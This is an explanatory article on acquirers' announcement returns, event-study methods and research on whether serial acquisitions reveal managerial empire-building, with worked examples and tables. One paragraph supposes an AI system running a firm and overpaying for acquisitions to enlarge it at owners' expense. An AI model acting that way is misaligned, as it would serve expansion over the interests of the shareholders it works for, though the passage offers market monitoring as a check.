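# Acquirer announcement returns and serial acquisitions as evidence of empire-building

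## What is an announcement return, and why might it reveal empire-building?

An announcement return is the change in a company's share price in the few days around its announcement that it will buy another company, excluding the change explained by the overall stock market. Economists have calculated it for tens of thousands of acquisitions, mostly to estimate what a purchase is worth to the buyer's shareholders. Some also treat it as evidence of managers' motives. If managers keep announcing acquisitions and the share price keeps falling on the news, they may be pursuing size for its own sake. This is usually called empire-building, meaning expansion that benefits a firm's managers at the expense of its owners.

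### Who gains when one company buys another

The acquirer, or bidder, is the company that buys or offers to buy another company, called the target. A target may be public, with listed shares, or it may be a private company or a subsidiary of a larger group. To win control of a public target, the acquirer nearly always has to offer more than the market price, because the target's shareholders could otherwise keep their shares. The premium is the excess of the offer over the target's earlier market value.

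The size of the premium depends on which earlier price it is measured from, because a target's shares tend to rise before the announcement. Maloney (2004), in *Mergers*, a set of lecture notes from Clemson University, tabulates ten studies in which target shares rose by an average of 11.8% in the weeks before the announcement and another 13.8% at the announcement. The premiums in the same notes range from 23%, measured from the price ten days before the offer, to 60% for final offers, measured from the price thirty days before the first rumour.

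Paying a premium makes sense if the two companies are worth more together than apart. That extra value is the synergy; it might come, for instance, from selling the target's product through the acquirer's distribution network. In a cash deal the arithmetic is short. Call the synergy S and the premium P, both in dollars:

- the target's owners gain P;
- the acquirer's owners gain S − P, which is the deal's net present value (NPV) to them;
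- the two groups together gain S, because the premium only moves money from one to the other.

So the acquirer's owners lose if the premium P is larger than the synergy S, even when the deal creates value overall. If there is no synergy, they lose the whole premium.

In practice the target's owners take most of the gain. Jensen's *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers* summarizes research to the mid-1980s. Premiums in hostile offers historically averaged more than 30%, and about 50% in the most recent years of that research. Acquirers' shareholders earned about 4% in hostile takeovers and roughly nothing in mergers, and the total gain was about 8% of the two companies' combined value. According to *Bidder-Specific Synergies and the Evolution of Acquirer Returns* (Dessaint, Eckbo and Golubov, 2023), three decades of larger samples have largely confirmed this division. *New Evidence and Perspectives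 on Mergers* (Andrade, Mitchell and Stafford, 2001) also found a positive market response for the two companies combined between 1973 and 1998.

Competition among bidders is one likely reason. When several companies could each produce the same synergy, they bid the price up until little of the gain remains for the winner. An ordinary, competently negotiated purchase should therefore give the acquirer a return of roughly zero, and only a clearly negative return raises the question of managers' motives.

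### Why managers might want the deal anyway

Shareholders own a listed company, but managers decide what it buys. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) argued that managers have reasons to grow a firm past the size that is best for its owners. Growth gives them power by putting more resources under their control, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Firms that reward middle managers with promotions instead of yearly bonuses also need growth to keep creating posts, so the pressure to grow comes from middle managers as well as those at the top.

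Jensen thought the conflict between managers and owners was sharpest in firms with a lot of free cash flow, meaning cash left over after the firm has funded every project with a positive NPV. By definition, the owners would be better off receiving that money. But paying it out shrinks what the managers control, and the next time they want to spend heavily, they must raise money from outside investors, who will scrutinize their plans. An acquisition can use up billions in a single decision and leaves the managers in control of what the money buys.

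Job security is another motive for expanding a firm. Shleifer and Vishny's *Management entrenchment* describes a chief executive who can run one kind of business better than any replacement, and who expands the firm in that business. Suppose the incumbent earns one percentage point more on the firm's assets than a successor would. Dismissal would then cost the owners $100m a year if the firm had $10bn of assets, and $200m if it had $20bn. Owners of a larger firm will therefore put up with more before they replace the chief executive, even if the expansion was a poor use of their money.

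Empire-building could also occur in an AI-run firm, where AI systems make the main decisions, including acquisitions, in place of human managers. A system that someone has set to enlarge the firm could overpay for targets even if it had no interest in pay or status. Outside investors would still see each announcement and revalue the firm's shares, so announcement returns might serve as a check on such a firm too.

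### How an event study works

Researchers isolate the reaction with an event study, which estimates what a share would have returned without the announcement and subtracts that from its actual return. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) gives the standard description. If investors are rational and prices reflect news immediately, researchers can use a few days of trading instead of waiting years for profit figures. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) counts 305 articles that refer to event studies in two leading finance journals between 2010 and 2025.

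The researcher first sets the event date, day 0. Ekkayokkaya (2023) stresses in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* that this must be the day the market first learns of the deal. A later date, such as the signing or the closing, would miss the reaction. The researcher then sets the event window around day 0, counted in trading days. The window [−1,+1] runs from the day before the announcement to the day after. Including the day after matters because companies often publish such news after the stock market has closed, and including the day before catches some leaks.

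Next comes the estimation window, an earlier and much longer stretch of ordinary trading. Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen (2020), in *The (Missing) Relation Between Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, whose sample holds more than 47,000 US acquisition announcements, use the period from 361 to 61 trading days before each one. Dessaint and colleagues use 300 to 46 days before. Over this window the researcher fits the market model, a straight line relating the share's daily return R to the market's return R_m:

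R = a + b·R_m + e

Here b measures how strongly the share's return moves with the market's, a is the share's average daily return after removing the market's part, and e is the remainder on a given day. Ordinary least squares estimates b as the covariance of R and R_m divided by the variance of R_m, and a as the share's mean return minus b times the market's mean return.

The two windows should not overlap. If the announcement days were used to estimate a and b, the estimate of normal returns would include some of the reaction, and MacKinlay points out that the method assumes the abnormal return alone captures the event. A gap of two or three months between the windows also keeps the effect of most pre-announcement rumours out of the estimate.

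For each day t of the event window the abnormal return is then the actual return minus the predicted one:

AR_t = R_t − (a + b·R_m,t)

Adding these up over the window gives the announcement return, which studies usually call CAR, for cumulative abnormal return:

CAR[−1,+1] = AR_−1 + AR_0 + AR_+1

A common alternative is [−5,+5], which covers eleven days instead of three. The wider window captures more of the leaks before the announcement and more of investors' revisions after it, but it also adds noise. With a long enough estimation window, the variance of the CAR is the number of days times the variance of e. If a share's unexplained daily movement has a standard deviation of 1.5%, its three-day CAR has a standard deviation of 2.6% and its eleven-day CAR has one of 5.0%. A fall of 6% would therefore be unusual over three days but not over eleven.

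This is why researchers rarely rely on a single deal. If the event windows do not overlap, the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of announcements. Averaging a hundred deals as noisy as this one would reduce it from 2.6% to about 0.26%. MacKinlay's example uses 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. The average abnormal return was 0.965% on the day of good news, with a standard error of 0.104%, and -0.679% on the day of bad news. When earnings were close to forecasts, it was indistinguishable from zero. The same arithmetic applies to a serial acquirer, a firm that makes many acquisitions in a few years. Its average return over ten deals would have a standard deviation of about 0.8%, so its record can be informative even if each deal is too noisy to interpret alone.

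Two further measures take the size of the firms into account. The dollar return is the announcement return times the acquirer's market value before the news. The combined return adds the dollar gains and losses of the acquirer and target, then divides the total by their joint market value before the news. The premium cancels out of that total, so Dessaint and colleagues use the combined return as a proxy for synergy. It is only available when the target has listed shares.

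### A worked example

Suppose an acquirer worth $50bn announces that it will pay $13bn in cash for a public target with a market value of $10bn. The premium is $3bn, or 30%. The acquirer's estimates from the estimation window are a = 0 and b = 1.2. On the announcement day, the market rises by 1.0% and the acquirer's share price falls by 4.8%.

Without the news, the share should have risen by 1.2 × 1.0% = 1.2%. The abnormal return is therefore −4.8% − 1.2% = −6.0%. If the share moves as predicted on the day before and the day after, the announcement return over [−1,+1] is also −6.0%, and the dollar return is −$3.0bn. The target gains $2.5bn after the same kind of adjustment.

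| | Value before | Abnormal change | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquirer | $50bn | −$3.0bn | −6.0% |
| Target | $10bn | +$2.5bn | +25.0% |
| Both together | $60bn | −$0.5bn | −0.8% |

The target's gain falls short of the $3bn premium because investors are not sure that the deal will close. If the target's shares would return to their old value after a failed deal, a gain of $2.5bn implies that investors see about an 83% chance of completion. If the acquirer's shares would also recover, its $3.0bn fall implies a loss of $3.6bn if the deal closes, made up of the $3bn premium and $0.6bn of negative synergy. This suggests that investors think the two companies are worth less together than apart. Had the acquirer lost only $1.5bn, the two companies would have gained a combined $1.0bn, suggesting that investors thought the combination worthwhile but the price too high.

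Another measure is the loss divided by the price paid. Here the acquirer's owners lose $3.0bn on a purchase of $13bn, or 23 cents per dollar spent. This ratio is useful when the acquirer is much larger than the target. For a company worth $500bn, the same $3.0bn loss would be a fall of only 0.6%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily price movements. The loss in this example is larger than the averages reported by Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2003) in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale*, which were 12 cents per dollar spent in the merger wave of 1998 to 2001 and 1.6 cents in the 1980s.

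### From a price fall to a motive

The announcement return doesn't measure managers' motives, so treating it as evidence of empire-building takes three more inferences, which come from different sources.

The first is that a negative announcement return means the deal has a negative NPV. Finance research has mostly taken this for granted. Ben-David and colleagues reviewed three leading journals from 1972 to 2021 and found that 92% of the articles that measured the value created by acquisitions used the announcement return. Maloney defends the practice by arguing that if investors regularly undervalued acquisitions when they first heard of them, anyone could profit by buying the acquirer's shares at every announcement, and no such trading rule is known to work.

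The second inference is that a bad deal indicates bad management. Maloney observes that firms are rarely forced to buy other firms, so an acquisition is close to a free choice and shows more about the people who made it than a loss from a recession or a strike would.

Anyone can misjudge one purchase, so a single fall in the acquirer's share price at announcement shows only a bad deal. But if managers keep buying despite the warning of repeated falls, the natural suspicion is that they are building an empire rather than trying to increase the value of their shareholders' stake.

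At least three other explanations fit the same falls in share price. Managers may suffer from hubris, sincerely overestimating what a target is worth or what they can do with it, and so overpay repeatedly while believing that they serve their owners. Bad luck can also spoil a purchase that was reasonable when the managers made it. Jensen himself attributed the failure of the oil companies' ventures into other industries partly to bad luck, since the minerals industry collapsed after several of them had bought mining firms, and partly to a lack of expertise outside oil. Finally, the fall may have little to do with the target, because an announcement can change what investors believe the acquirer would be worth without the deal (its stand-alone value). For example, a company whose own research project has failed may try to buy a replacement, and its shares may then drop because investors have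 just learned of the failure.

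## Do acquirers' shares usually fall when a deal is announced?

Usually they do not. Dessaint and colleagues measured acquirers' abnormal returns over a seven-day window around the announcements of 23,553 acquisitions by listed US companies between 1981 and 2017. The mean was +0.97% and the median +0.33%, so slightly more than half of the abnormal returns were positive. But 0.33% is much smaller than a share's ordinary movement over seven days, and for a typical deal a fall is almost as likely as a rise.

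The belief that acquirers' shares fall comes largely from research on public targets. Schneider and Spalt (2022), in *Bidder and Target Size Effects in M&A Are Not Driven by Overconfidence*, surveyed 88 articles in leading journals that try to explain acquirers' announcement returns and found that 41% covered only public targets. In their own sample of about 27,000 US deals from 1981 to 2014, public targets make up less than 15% of the deals but account for about 64% of the money spent. On average, acquirers of public targets lost 1.4%, while acquirers of private companies and subsidiaries gained 1.4%.

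### Where the losses lie

Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2003), in *Do Shareholders of Acquiring Firms Gain from Acquisitions?*, sorted 12,023 completed US acquisitions from 1980 to 2001 by type of target, means of payment and size of acquirer. They count an acquirer as small if its market value would place it among the smallest quarter of companies on the New York Stock Exchange, and 46% of the acquirers are small by this definition. The table gives the average three-day announcement return for each group. The two payment columns exclude deals that mixed cash with shares or other payment, but the other columns include them.

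| Target | All deals | Shares only | Cash only | Small acquirers | Larger acquirers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | −1.0% | −2.0% | +0.4% | +1.0% | −1.7% |
| Private | +1.5% | +1.5% | +1.2% | +2.1% | +0.7% |
| Subsidiary | +2.0% | +2.7% | +1.7% | +3.2% | +1.0% |
| All targets | +1.1% | +0.2% | +1.4% | +2.3% | +0.1% |

Public companies are the only type of target on which acquirers lose on average. Average returns are lowest when a larger acquirer buys a public target with its own shares (−2.4% over 901 deals).

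Bargaining probably explains part of the gap between public and other targets. The owner of a private company may want to retire, and a parent company may need the money from selling a subsidiary, so either might accept a lower price from a buyer who can pay now. The scattered shareholders of a listed company have a reason to hold out, because anyone who keeps their shares while the others sell will benefit from the new owner's improvements. The acquirer therefore has to offer them a price that includes much of that gain.

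Competition among acquirers strengthens the sellers' position further. Only 4.5% of the public targets in Moeller and colleagues' sample drew more than one public bid, but a single public bid can follow a private auction among many firms. *Corporate Takeovers* (Eckbo, Malenko and Thorburn, 2025) reviews the theory and evidence on how bidders compete with potential rivals, starting with the decision to bid. Evidence from other countries also fits the competition argument. In *Gains from Mergers and Acquisitions Around the World*, Alexandridis, Petmezas and Travlos found that outside the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, the three most competitive takeover markets, acquirers of public targets pay lower premiums and gain when the deal is announced.

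But hard bargaining should not push an acquirer's gain below zero, because an acquirer can always walk away. Moeller and colleagues concede that their bargaining arguments explain why acquirers gain less on public targets but not why they lose.

### How a positive average can hide a loss in dollars

Suppose ten companies each announce one acquisition, nine of them small and one very large:

| | Number | Market value of each | Price each pays | Announcement return | Dollar return of each |
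|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small acquirers | 9 | $100m | $20m | +2% | +$2m |
| Large acquirer | 1 | $50bn | $10bn | −2% | −$1,000m |

The average announcement return is (9 × 2% − 2%) ÷ 10 = +1.6%. But the owners of the ten companies lose $982m in total, because the small acquirers gain only $18m and the large one loses $1bn. Each small acquirer gains 10 cents per dollar spent and the large one loses 10 cents, so the average deal gains 8 cents per dollar. But the ten companies together spend $10.18bn and lose $982m, a loss of 9.6 cents per dollar.

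In the deals Moeller and colleagues studied, the average acquisition gained acquirers' shareholders 5.8 cents per dollar spent. Across all the deals, however, shareholders lost $218bn on purchases of roughly $3 trillion, or about 7 cents per dollar. Small acquirers gained $8bn and larger ones lost $226bn. By type of target, acquirers lost $257bn on public companies and $7bn on private ones, and gained $45bn on subsidiaries.

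Acquirers' shareholders lost an average of 5.9 cents per dollar spent on a public target, counting every deal equally. Total spending on public targets was about $2.2 trillion (the average price times the number of deals), and the loss was about 12 cents per dollar of that total. Most of the loss came at the end of the period, when a few very large deals went badly. Shareholders would have lost money overall even without those deals. They had already lost about $10bn by the end of 1993, and they gained in only five of the 22 years.

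Equal weighting is right for measuring how well a typical acquirer buys. Dollar weighting is better for measuring what acquisitions cost shareholders as a group, although a few very large ones can dominate the result. The positive average of about 1% is weak evidence against empire-building, because that theory is mainly about managers of large firms with cash to spare, and small firms made nearly half of these deals.

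### Do small acquirers buy better?

Small acquirers' announcement returns were still 1.55 percentage points higher than large acquirers' after Moeller and colleagues controlled for the type of target, the means of payment and other features of the deal. One explanation is that managers of large firms are more prone to hubris, or freer to spend at shareholders' expense. Another is that when a large firm turns to acquisitions, investors learn that it has run out of good projects of its own and lower their estimate of its stand-alone value.

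Moeller and colleagues also looked for more direct signs of a conflict between managers and owners, with mixed results. Among larger acquirers, firms whose market value was below the book value of their assets, a sign of poor growth prospects, earned 0.87 points less on cash deals. A measure of free cash flow, which is central to Jensen's theory, had no significant effect.

Schneider and Spalt argue that the size gap is mostly arithmetic. Let B be the acquirer's market value, T the price of the target, and R the acquirer's gain or loss per dollar spent. The dollar return is then R × T, and the announcement return is

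return = R × T ÷ B

An acquirer that loses 8 cents per dollar on a $1bn public target loses $80m, which is 1.6% of a $5bn acquirer's value but only 0.16% of a $50bn acquirer's. If the target is instead private and the acquirer gains 7 cents per dollar, the returns are +1.4% and +0.14% respectively. The smaller firm looks worse in the public deal and better in the private one, although both managers bought equally well each time.

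The general version comes from differentiating the return with respect to B while holding T fixed:

change in return per unit of B = (change in R per unit of B) × T ÷ B − R × T ÷ B²

The first term measures whether larger firms make better or worse deals per dollar, which is the effect most researchers have had in mind. The second term is pure scaling, and its sign is the opposite of R's. Schneider and Spalt estimate R at about −8% for public targets and +7% for the rest, so if scaling dominates, larger acquirers should have higher returns on public targets and lower returns on private ones.

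When the researchers compared acquirers of similarly sized targets, they found that the largest fifth of acquirers had announcement returns 0.8 percentage points higher than the smallest fifth when buying public targets, but about 4 points lower when buying private companies and subsidiaries. Earlier researchers mostly missed this reversal because large acquirers tend to buy large targets, which magnify the loss on a public deal, and only 30% of the 88 articles controlled for target size.

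The reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that firm size is a proxy for hubris or self-serving management. If it were right, managers of large firms would have to be more overconfident than others when they buy a private company and less overconfident when they buy a listed one. Schneider and Spalt also could not reject the hypothesis that R itself is the same in all size groups.

However, scaling cannot explain why small acquirers in Moeller and colleagues' table gained 1.0% on public targets while larger ones lost 1.7%. Multiplying R by T ÷ B changes the size of a return but never its sign. At least some small firms seem to have made better deals per dollar. Schneider and Spalt claim only that the size pattern is poor evidence for hubris and managers' self-interest, not that these are irrelevant to acquisitions. The loss of about 8 cents per dollar on public targets still needs an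 explanation.

### The penalty for paying in shares

Acquirers of public targets earn much lower announcement returns when they pay with their own shares. In Schneider and Spalt's sample, these acquirers gained 0.4% in cash deals and lost 2.7% in share deals. This difference does not necessarily mean that managers who pay in shares choose worse targets.

Golubov, Petmezas and Travlos (2015), in *Do Stock-Financed Acquisitions Destroy Value?*, point out that such an acquirer is doing two things at once. It is buying a company, and it is issuing new shares to pay for it. The market reaction is therefore roughly a sum:

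return on a share deal ≈ return from the takeover + return from the share issue

The share issue matters because managers know more about their firm than investors do, and they prefer to issue shares when they think the price is too high. Investors understand this and mark the price down when a firm announces an issue. When listed companies sell new shares to the public for cash, with no acquisition involved, their share price falls by about 2–3% at the announcement.

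To separate the effect of the takeover from the effect of issuing shares, Golubov and colleagues studied ordinary share issues and estimated how the fall in share price varies with the issuer's size, its valuation, the relative size of the issue and other characteristics. They used this estimate to predict how far each acquirer's shares would have fallen if it had only issued shares. As a check, they also matched each acquirer with the most similar issuers and used those firms' actual returns. If an acquirer's shares fell by 2.5% and comparable issuers' shares fell by 2.3%, for example, the takeover itself would account for a fall of only 0.2 percentage points. After they subtracted the effect of issuing shares, the average remaining return was no different from the return on cash deals.

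One objection is that investors may mark down a company's shares when it issues new ones because they expect managers to waste the proceeds. The predicted fall would then already include the cost of bad investments, and subtracting it would make the acquisitions look better than they were. Golubov and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with share issues that revealed little about the use of the money, and with exchanges of new shares for existing debt, which bring in no cash to waste. The result held in both cases.

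Moeller and colleagues had doubted the signalling explanation because small acquirers lost only 0.7% when they bought public targets with shares, much less than the usual fall for a share issue. Comparing share deals with cash deals removes most of the difficulty. Small acquirers gained 2.8% on public targets in cash deals, so the penalty for paying in shares was about 3.6 points. For larger acquirers, the return went from −0.4% with cash to −2.4% with shares, a penalty of 2.0 points. The penalty for larger acquirers is at the lower end of the usual 2–3% fall, and the penalty for small acquirers is somewhat above it. (Only 95 small acquirers bought a public target for cash alone, so their figure is rough.)

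Arbitrageurs' trading adds to the penalty. After a share deal is announced, they often buy the target's shares and sell borrowed shares of the acquirer, betting that the gap between the two prices will disappear when the deal is completed. Their sales push down the acquirer's price whether or not the acquisition is a good one. Golubov and colleagues confirmed this effect but found that the signal from the share issue mattered more.

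In Moeller and colleagues' sample, by contrast, acquirers of private companies gained 1.5% when they paid in shares and 1.2% when they paid in cash. A private company usually has only a few owners, who can examine the acquirer's business before they accept its shares. Their acceptance may reassure other investors, and a new large shareholder may also watch the managers more closely.

The share-issue explanation accounts for one apparent sign of bad management, but researchers still disagree about acquirers whose shares are clearly overpriced. Jensen later argued that overpriced shares weaken the discipline on managers and tempt them into bad acquisitions. Golubov and colleagues' results mostly contradict him, although they found limited evidence of inferior share deals during the stock-market bubble and among cash-rich acquirers. They also cite two conflicting studies of overvalued acquirers.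 Fu, Lin and Officer found that these firms paid higher premiums and performed worse in the long run, while Ben-David, Drake and Roulstone found that they did no worse than equally overvalued firms that made no acquisitions.

### Forty years of flat averages

Average announcement returns have shown no clear trend since the 1980s. Dessaint and colleagues found this surprising because corporate governance seemed to have improved, executives and directors were better educated, and financial markets had perhaps become more informative. They suspected that the average stayed flat because the firms making acquisitions had changed.

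An invented example shows how this can happen. In the first decade, only firm A makes acquisitions, and its average return is 1%. In the next decade, A's average return rises to 3%, but firm B also starts buying and earns −1%. The average across the two firms is still 1%, even though A, the only firm that bought in both decades, improved by 2 points.

To separate these effects, Dessaint and colleagues added firm fixed effects to their regression, which give each acquirer its own constant level of return. The regression then estimates the trend by comparing each firm's later deals with its own earlier ones. In the example, it would find a rise of 2 points common to all acquirers and a constant level for B that is 4 points below A's. B's lower level reduces the average level of the firms buying in the second decade by 2 points, which cancels the rise.

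The part of returns common to all acquirers was 5.4 points higher in 2017 than in the 1980s, but a fall in the average constant level of the firms making acquisitions offset most of this rise. As a check, Dessaint and colleagues randomly shuffled the firms' identities among each year's deals and reran the regression, 1,000 times. The upward trend was 0.17 points a year in the real data, but it averaged 0.06 in the shuffled data and never exceeded 0.09, so the steeper trend depends on which firm made which deal.

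No single firm's record covers the whole rise. The median acquirer made its first and last bids less than five years apart, so the regression estimates the 37-year trend by combining many short, overlapping records. It also assumes that each firm's own level stays constant.

Dessaint and colleagues attribute the fall in acquirers' average level to a loss of uniqueness. An acquirer with a distribution network that no rival can match can keep much of the synergy, but one that offers only cash competes with every other firm that has cash, so the target's owners collect most of the gain. By several measures, the winning acquirer has become more like the next-best potential buyer since the 1980s. The rising common part would then reflect growing synergies, and the combined returns of acquirers and public targets did increase over the period. Dessaint and colleagues could not find out why synergies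 grew, as learning from earlier deals, better corporate governance and rising industry concentration did not explain it.

*Value Creation from M&As* (Alexandridis, Antypas and Travlos, 2017), a study of 26,078 deals by US acquirers between 1990 and 2015, finds a much sharper break after the 2008 financial crisis. The average return on public targets rose from −1.08% in 1990–2009 to +1.05% in 2010–2015, while returns on private targets barely changed. Deals for public targets paid for in shares no longer lost money. On deals of at least $500m for public or private targets, the average return reached +2.54%, and the acquirer's shareholders gained an average of $62m, compared with an average loss of $263m before 2010.

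Alexandridis and colleagues credit better corporate governance. The share of independent directors on acquirers' boards rose from about 65% to about 80%, and top executives received more of their pay in shares and options. To test whether such changes raised returns, they used the 2010–2015 period to isolate the shift in governance after the crisis. This works only if the period affected returns through governance alone. But borrowing also became very cheap after the crisis, which could have made acquisitions more profitable under any board.

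The improvement may not have lasted. In Dessaint and colleagues' data, which run two years longer, the rise after the crisis had largely reversed by the end of 2017. But their yearly averages cover all types of target, so returns on public targets alone could have held up better. Neither study includes deals from the 2020s.

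## Why do a few very large deals account for most of the recorded losses?

Acquirers' losses are concentrated in a few years as well as in a few deals. *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale*, by Moeller and colleagues, covers the same 12,023 US acquisitions as their study of firm size. Acquirers' shareholders lost $7bn in the 1980s and gained $24bn between 1991 and 1997. From 1998 to 2001 they lost $240bn on purchases of about $2 trillion, or 12 cents per dollar spent.

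In 1998–2001, acquirers and public targets together lost $134bn, so the acquirers' losses did not simply go to the targets' owners. In the 1980s, the targets' gains had more than covered the acquirers' losses. Overpayment alone can't produce a combined loss, since it only moves money from the acquirer's shareholders to the target's. Even so, the average acquirer announcement return in 1998–2001 was +0.7%.

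### The 87 deals

Moeller and colleagues define a large-loss deal as one that cost the acquirer's shareholders more than $1bn in 2001 dollars. Of the 4,136 deals from 1998 to 2001, 87 met this definition, making up 2% of the deals and 43% of the spending. Acquirers' shareholders lost $397bn on these 87 deals and gained $157bn on the rest. More than half of the $397bn loss came from 38 deals announced in 2000.

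Removing only the worst outcomes makes the remaining deals look better than they were. The same data also contain about 56 deals that gained more than $1bn each, and taking those out as well leaves almost nothing:

| Deals announced 1998–2001 | Number | Total dollar return |
|---|---|---|
| Lost more than $1bn | 87 | −$397bn |
| Gained more than $1bn | about 56 | about +$161bn |
| All others | about 3,990 | about −$4bn |
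| Total | 4,136 | −$240bn |

So the ordinary deals roughly broke even, and the total depends on why the very large losses outweighed the very large gains.

For all but four of the large-loss acquirers, the fall was too large to dismiss as ordinary movement in their own shares. Large firms can lose $1bn by chance in volatile years, and the median acquirer in this group was worth $28bn, so a fall of 3.5% was enough. But the average abnormal return was −10.6%, while firms in the same industries fell by only about 0.5% on the same days. When Moeller and colleagues dropped every deal that coincided with other bad news about the acquirer, and kept those that coincided with good news, the total loss still exceeded $300bn. Short-selling by arbitrageurs doesn't explain the losses either, since that pressure should soon reverse, and the average cumulative abnormal return was still −10.5% ten days after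 the announcement and −15.0% after sixty.

These deals had the usual features of poorly received acquisitions. Three-quarters of the targets were public, and on average 72% of the payment was in shares. However, a model fitted to deals from 1980–1997 predicted at most a fifth of the average fall. Premiums may have been 8 to 10 percentage points higher than in comparable deals, but the premium data were too noisy to establish this.

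### Losses larger than the price

If a company pays $1bn for a target that turns out to be worthless, the acquirer's shareholders lose $1bn, or one dollar per dollar spent. They can lose more only if the purchase damages the acquirer's existing business, or if investors decide that this business was worth less than they had thought.

In the 87 deals, the average loss was $2.31 per dollar spent. That average counts every deal equally, so a few cheap targets bought by very large firms can raise it. The median loss was 73 cents, and the total loss divided by total spending was 46 cents. Even 46 cents is hard to explain by overpayment alone, because a company that pays a 50% premium and gets no synergy loses 33 cents per dollar spent, the third of the price that is premium. Moeller and colleagues conclude that part of the loss was probably a markdown of the acquirer's stand-alone value.

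Withdrawn bids provide a rough test of why the acquirer's shares fell. The price should recover when the bid is called off if investors disliked the deal itself, but not if the announcement had revealed bad news about the acquirer. Moeller and colleagues found only six withdrawn bids that had cost the acquirer's shareholders more than $1bn at announcement. Two of the acquirers regained roughly what they had lost, three barely moved and one fell sharply. In three other cases a rival made a competing offer for the target, and the first bidder's shares rose by an average of 2.2%, which is not statistically different from zero. Both explanations seem to be right some of the time, but nine cases are too few to show which matters more.

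It is also unclear what the bad news was. Moeller and colleagues think it more plausible that the firms had run out of profitable companies to buy than that they lacked good projects of their own. Investors already knew that these serial acquirers grew by buying companies, so a lack of internal projects was probably not news.

### Highly valued firms with good records

The large-loss acquirers differed from the firms in Jensen's free cash flow theory, which have plenty of cash and few good uses for it. They held no more cash, relative to their assets, than other acquirers, and investors expected them to grow fast. Their median Tobin's q, the market value of a firm's assets divided by their book value, was 3.2, compared with 1.5 for other acquirers of the period.

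The acquisitions these firms made in the two years before their first large-loss deal gained shareholders $20bn, while those they made in the two years after it lost $110bn. The average return fell from +2.0% in the year before to −3.3% in the year after, although these averages cover only 26 and 18 firms, respectively.

A high valuation cannot be the whole explanation, because the same firms had been highly valued when investors welcomed their earlier deals. Jensen's *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005) offers a reason why such firms might go wrong. When a share price is far above what any achievable earnings would justify, managers cannot meet investors' expectations by ordinary means. To keep the price up, they have to make the firm appear to be still growing, and they may resort to unwarranted acquisitions, unprofitable investments, manipulated earnings or fraud. The high price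 also gives them more freedom, so they can keep buying after the good targets are gone.

This motive differs from the one in Jensen's earlier theory because the managers are protecting a share price, and a larger firm is a by-product. The two motives would be hard for an outsider to tell apart, since both lead to a string of acquisitions that leave owners worse off.

An investor who bought shares in each acquirer after its large-loss announcement would have lost 53% between January 1998 and the end of 2002, while the market lost 5% and firms of similar size in the same industries lost 14%. Moeller and colleagues warn that this is a single historical episode. They also did not match the comparison firms by valuation, so the gap may mostly show that the acquirers' shares had been overpriced and would have fallen eventually, whatever the firms bought.

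### AOL's purchase of Time Warner

In January 2000 the internet company AOL agreed to buy Time Warner, an older media group, with its own shares. According to Savor and Lu, in *Do Stock Mergers Create Value for Acquirers?*, the premium was 48% and AOL's shares fell by 17.5% over three days. An event study would record this as one of the worst acquisitions ever made. Yet Savor and Lu describe the deal as "almost universally regarded as beneficial to AOL's long-term shareholders", because AOL had exchanged overpriced shares for a business with more solid value.

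An invented example shows how an acquirer's owners can gain from overpaying. The acquirer's shares trade at a total of $100bn but are really worth $40bn. The target is worth $50bn, and the acquirer pays $74bn for it in new shares, a premium of 48%. The deal creates no synergy.

- The target's owners receive 74 ÷ 174 = 42.5% of the combined company, and the acquirer's owners keep 57.5%.
- The combined company is really worth $40bn + $50bn = $90bn.
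- The acquirer's owners end up with 57.5% of $90bn, or $51.7bn, instead of $40bn.
- The target's owners end up with $38.3bn instead of $50bn.

In general, let M be the acquirer's market value, V its true value, P the price paid in shares and T the target's true value. The acquirer's owners hold a fraction M ÷ (M + P) of a company worth V + T. With no synergy, that is more than V whenever

M ÷ V > P ÷ T

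The acquirer therefore has to be more overpriced than the offer. Here M ÷ V is 2.5 and P ÷ T is 1.48. If the acquirer had paid $74bn in cash, its owners would have lost $24bn.

The acquirer's share price may still fall at the announcement, as it usually does when a firm issues shares. Shareholders who sell that week lose money, but those who would have held on until the price collapsed anyway are better off with the deal, at the expense of the target's long-term owners.

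### Completed and failed bids

Share-financed acquirers tend to do worse than the market for years after the announcement, but that alone doesn't show the deals were bad. Savor and Lu point out that the most overpriced firms have the strongest reason to pay in shares, so poor later returns are to be expected even if the deals help. A useful test would compare the acquirers' returns with what the same firms would have earned without the acquisition.

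Savor and Lu used bidders whose deals fell through as a stand-in. They looked up why each bid had failed and kept only those stopped by regulators, a rival's offer or unexpected trouble at the target. This excluded bids that might have failed because the acquirer's shares were overpriced, for instance because the target refused to accept them. Mattel's 1996 bid for Hasbro, a rival toymaker, ostensibly collapsed over competition law, but Savor and Lu classed it as a rejection because Hasbro had sought the regulators' help.

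That left 72 failed share bids and 76 failed cash bids between 1978 and 2003. For each acquirer, Savor and Lu subtracted the return on up to ten firms of similar size and valuation in the same industry:

| Time since announcement | Share bids, completed | Share bids, failed | Advantage of completing, share bids | Advantage of completing, cash bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | −7.0% | −20.6% | 13.6 points | 5.7 points |
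| Two years | −9.7% | −31.9% | 22.2 points | −2.6 points |
| Three years | −13.1% | −44.2% | 31.2 points | −7.6 points |

Completing a share deal was associated with much smaller losses than failing to complete one. For cash bids, the differences were not statistically significant, as one would expect if the benefit came from paying with overpriced shares.

The share prices of companies bidding with their own stock rose on average when their deals collapsed, so investors did not react as if the failure itself had harmed the bidders. The telecommunications company WorldCom gained 10.7% over three days when it abandoned its bid for Sprint in July 2000. Within two years an accounting scandal had destroyed WorldCom, and its shareholders lost everything. Savor and Lu cite WorldCom as an illustration, but it had made too many recent share bids to qualify for their main sample. Theories of empire-building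 and hubris also predict the rise at termination, as Savor and Lu acknowledge, and arbitrageurs buying back borrowed shares could cause it too.

The 31-point advantage is probably too large to come from overpriced shares alone. When Savor and Lu combined each failed bidder's return with that of a group of firms resembling its target, the three-year result improved by only 11.8 points. The rest could come from lost synergies, some harm from the failed deal, or chance in a small sample. Even the smaller figure suggests that many share deals left long-term owners better off.

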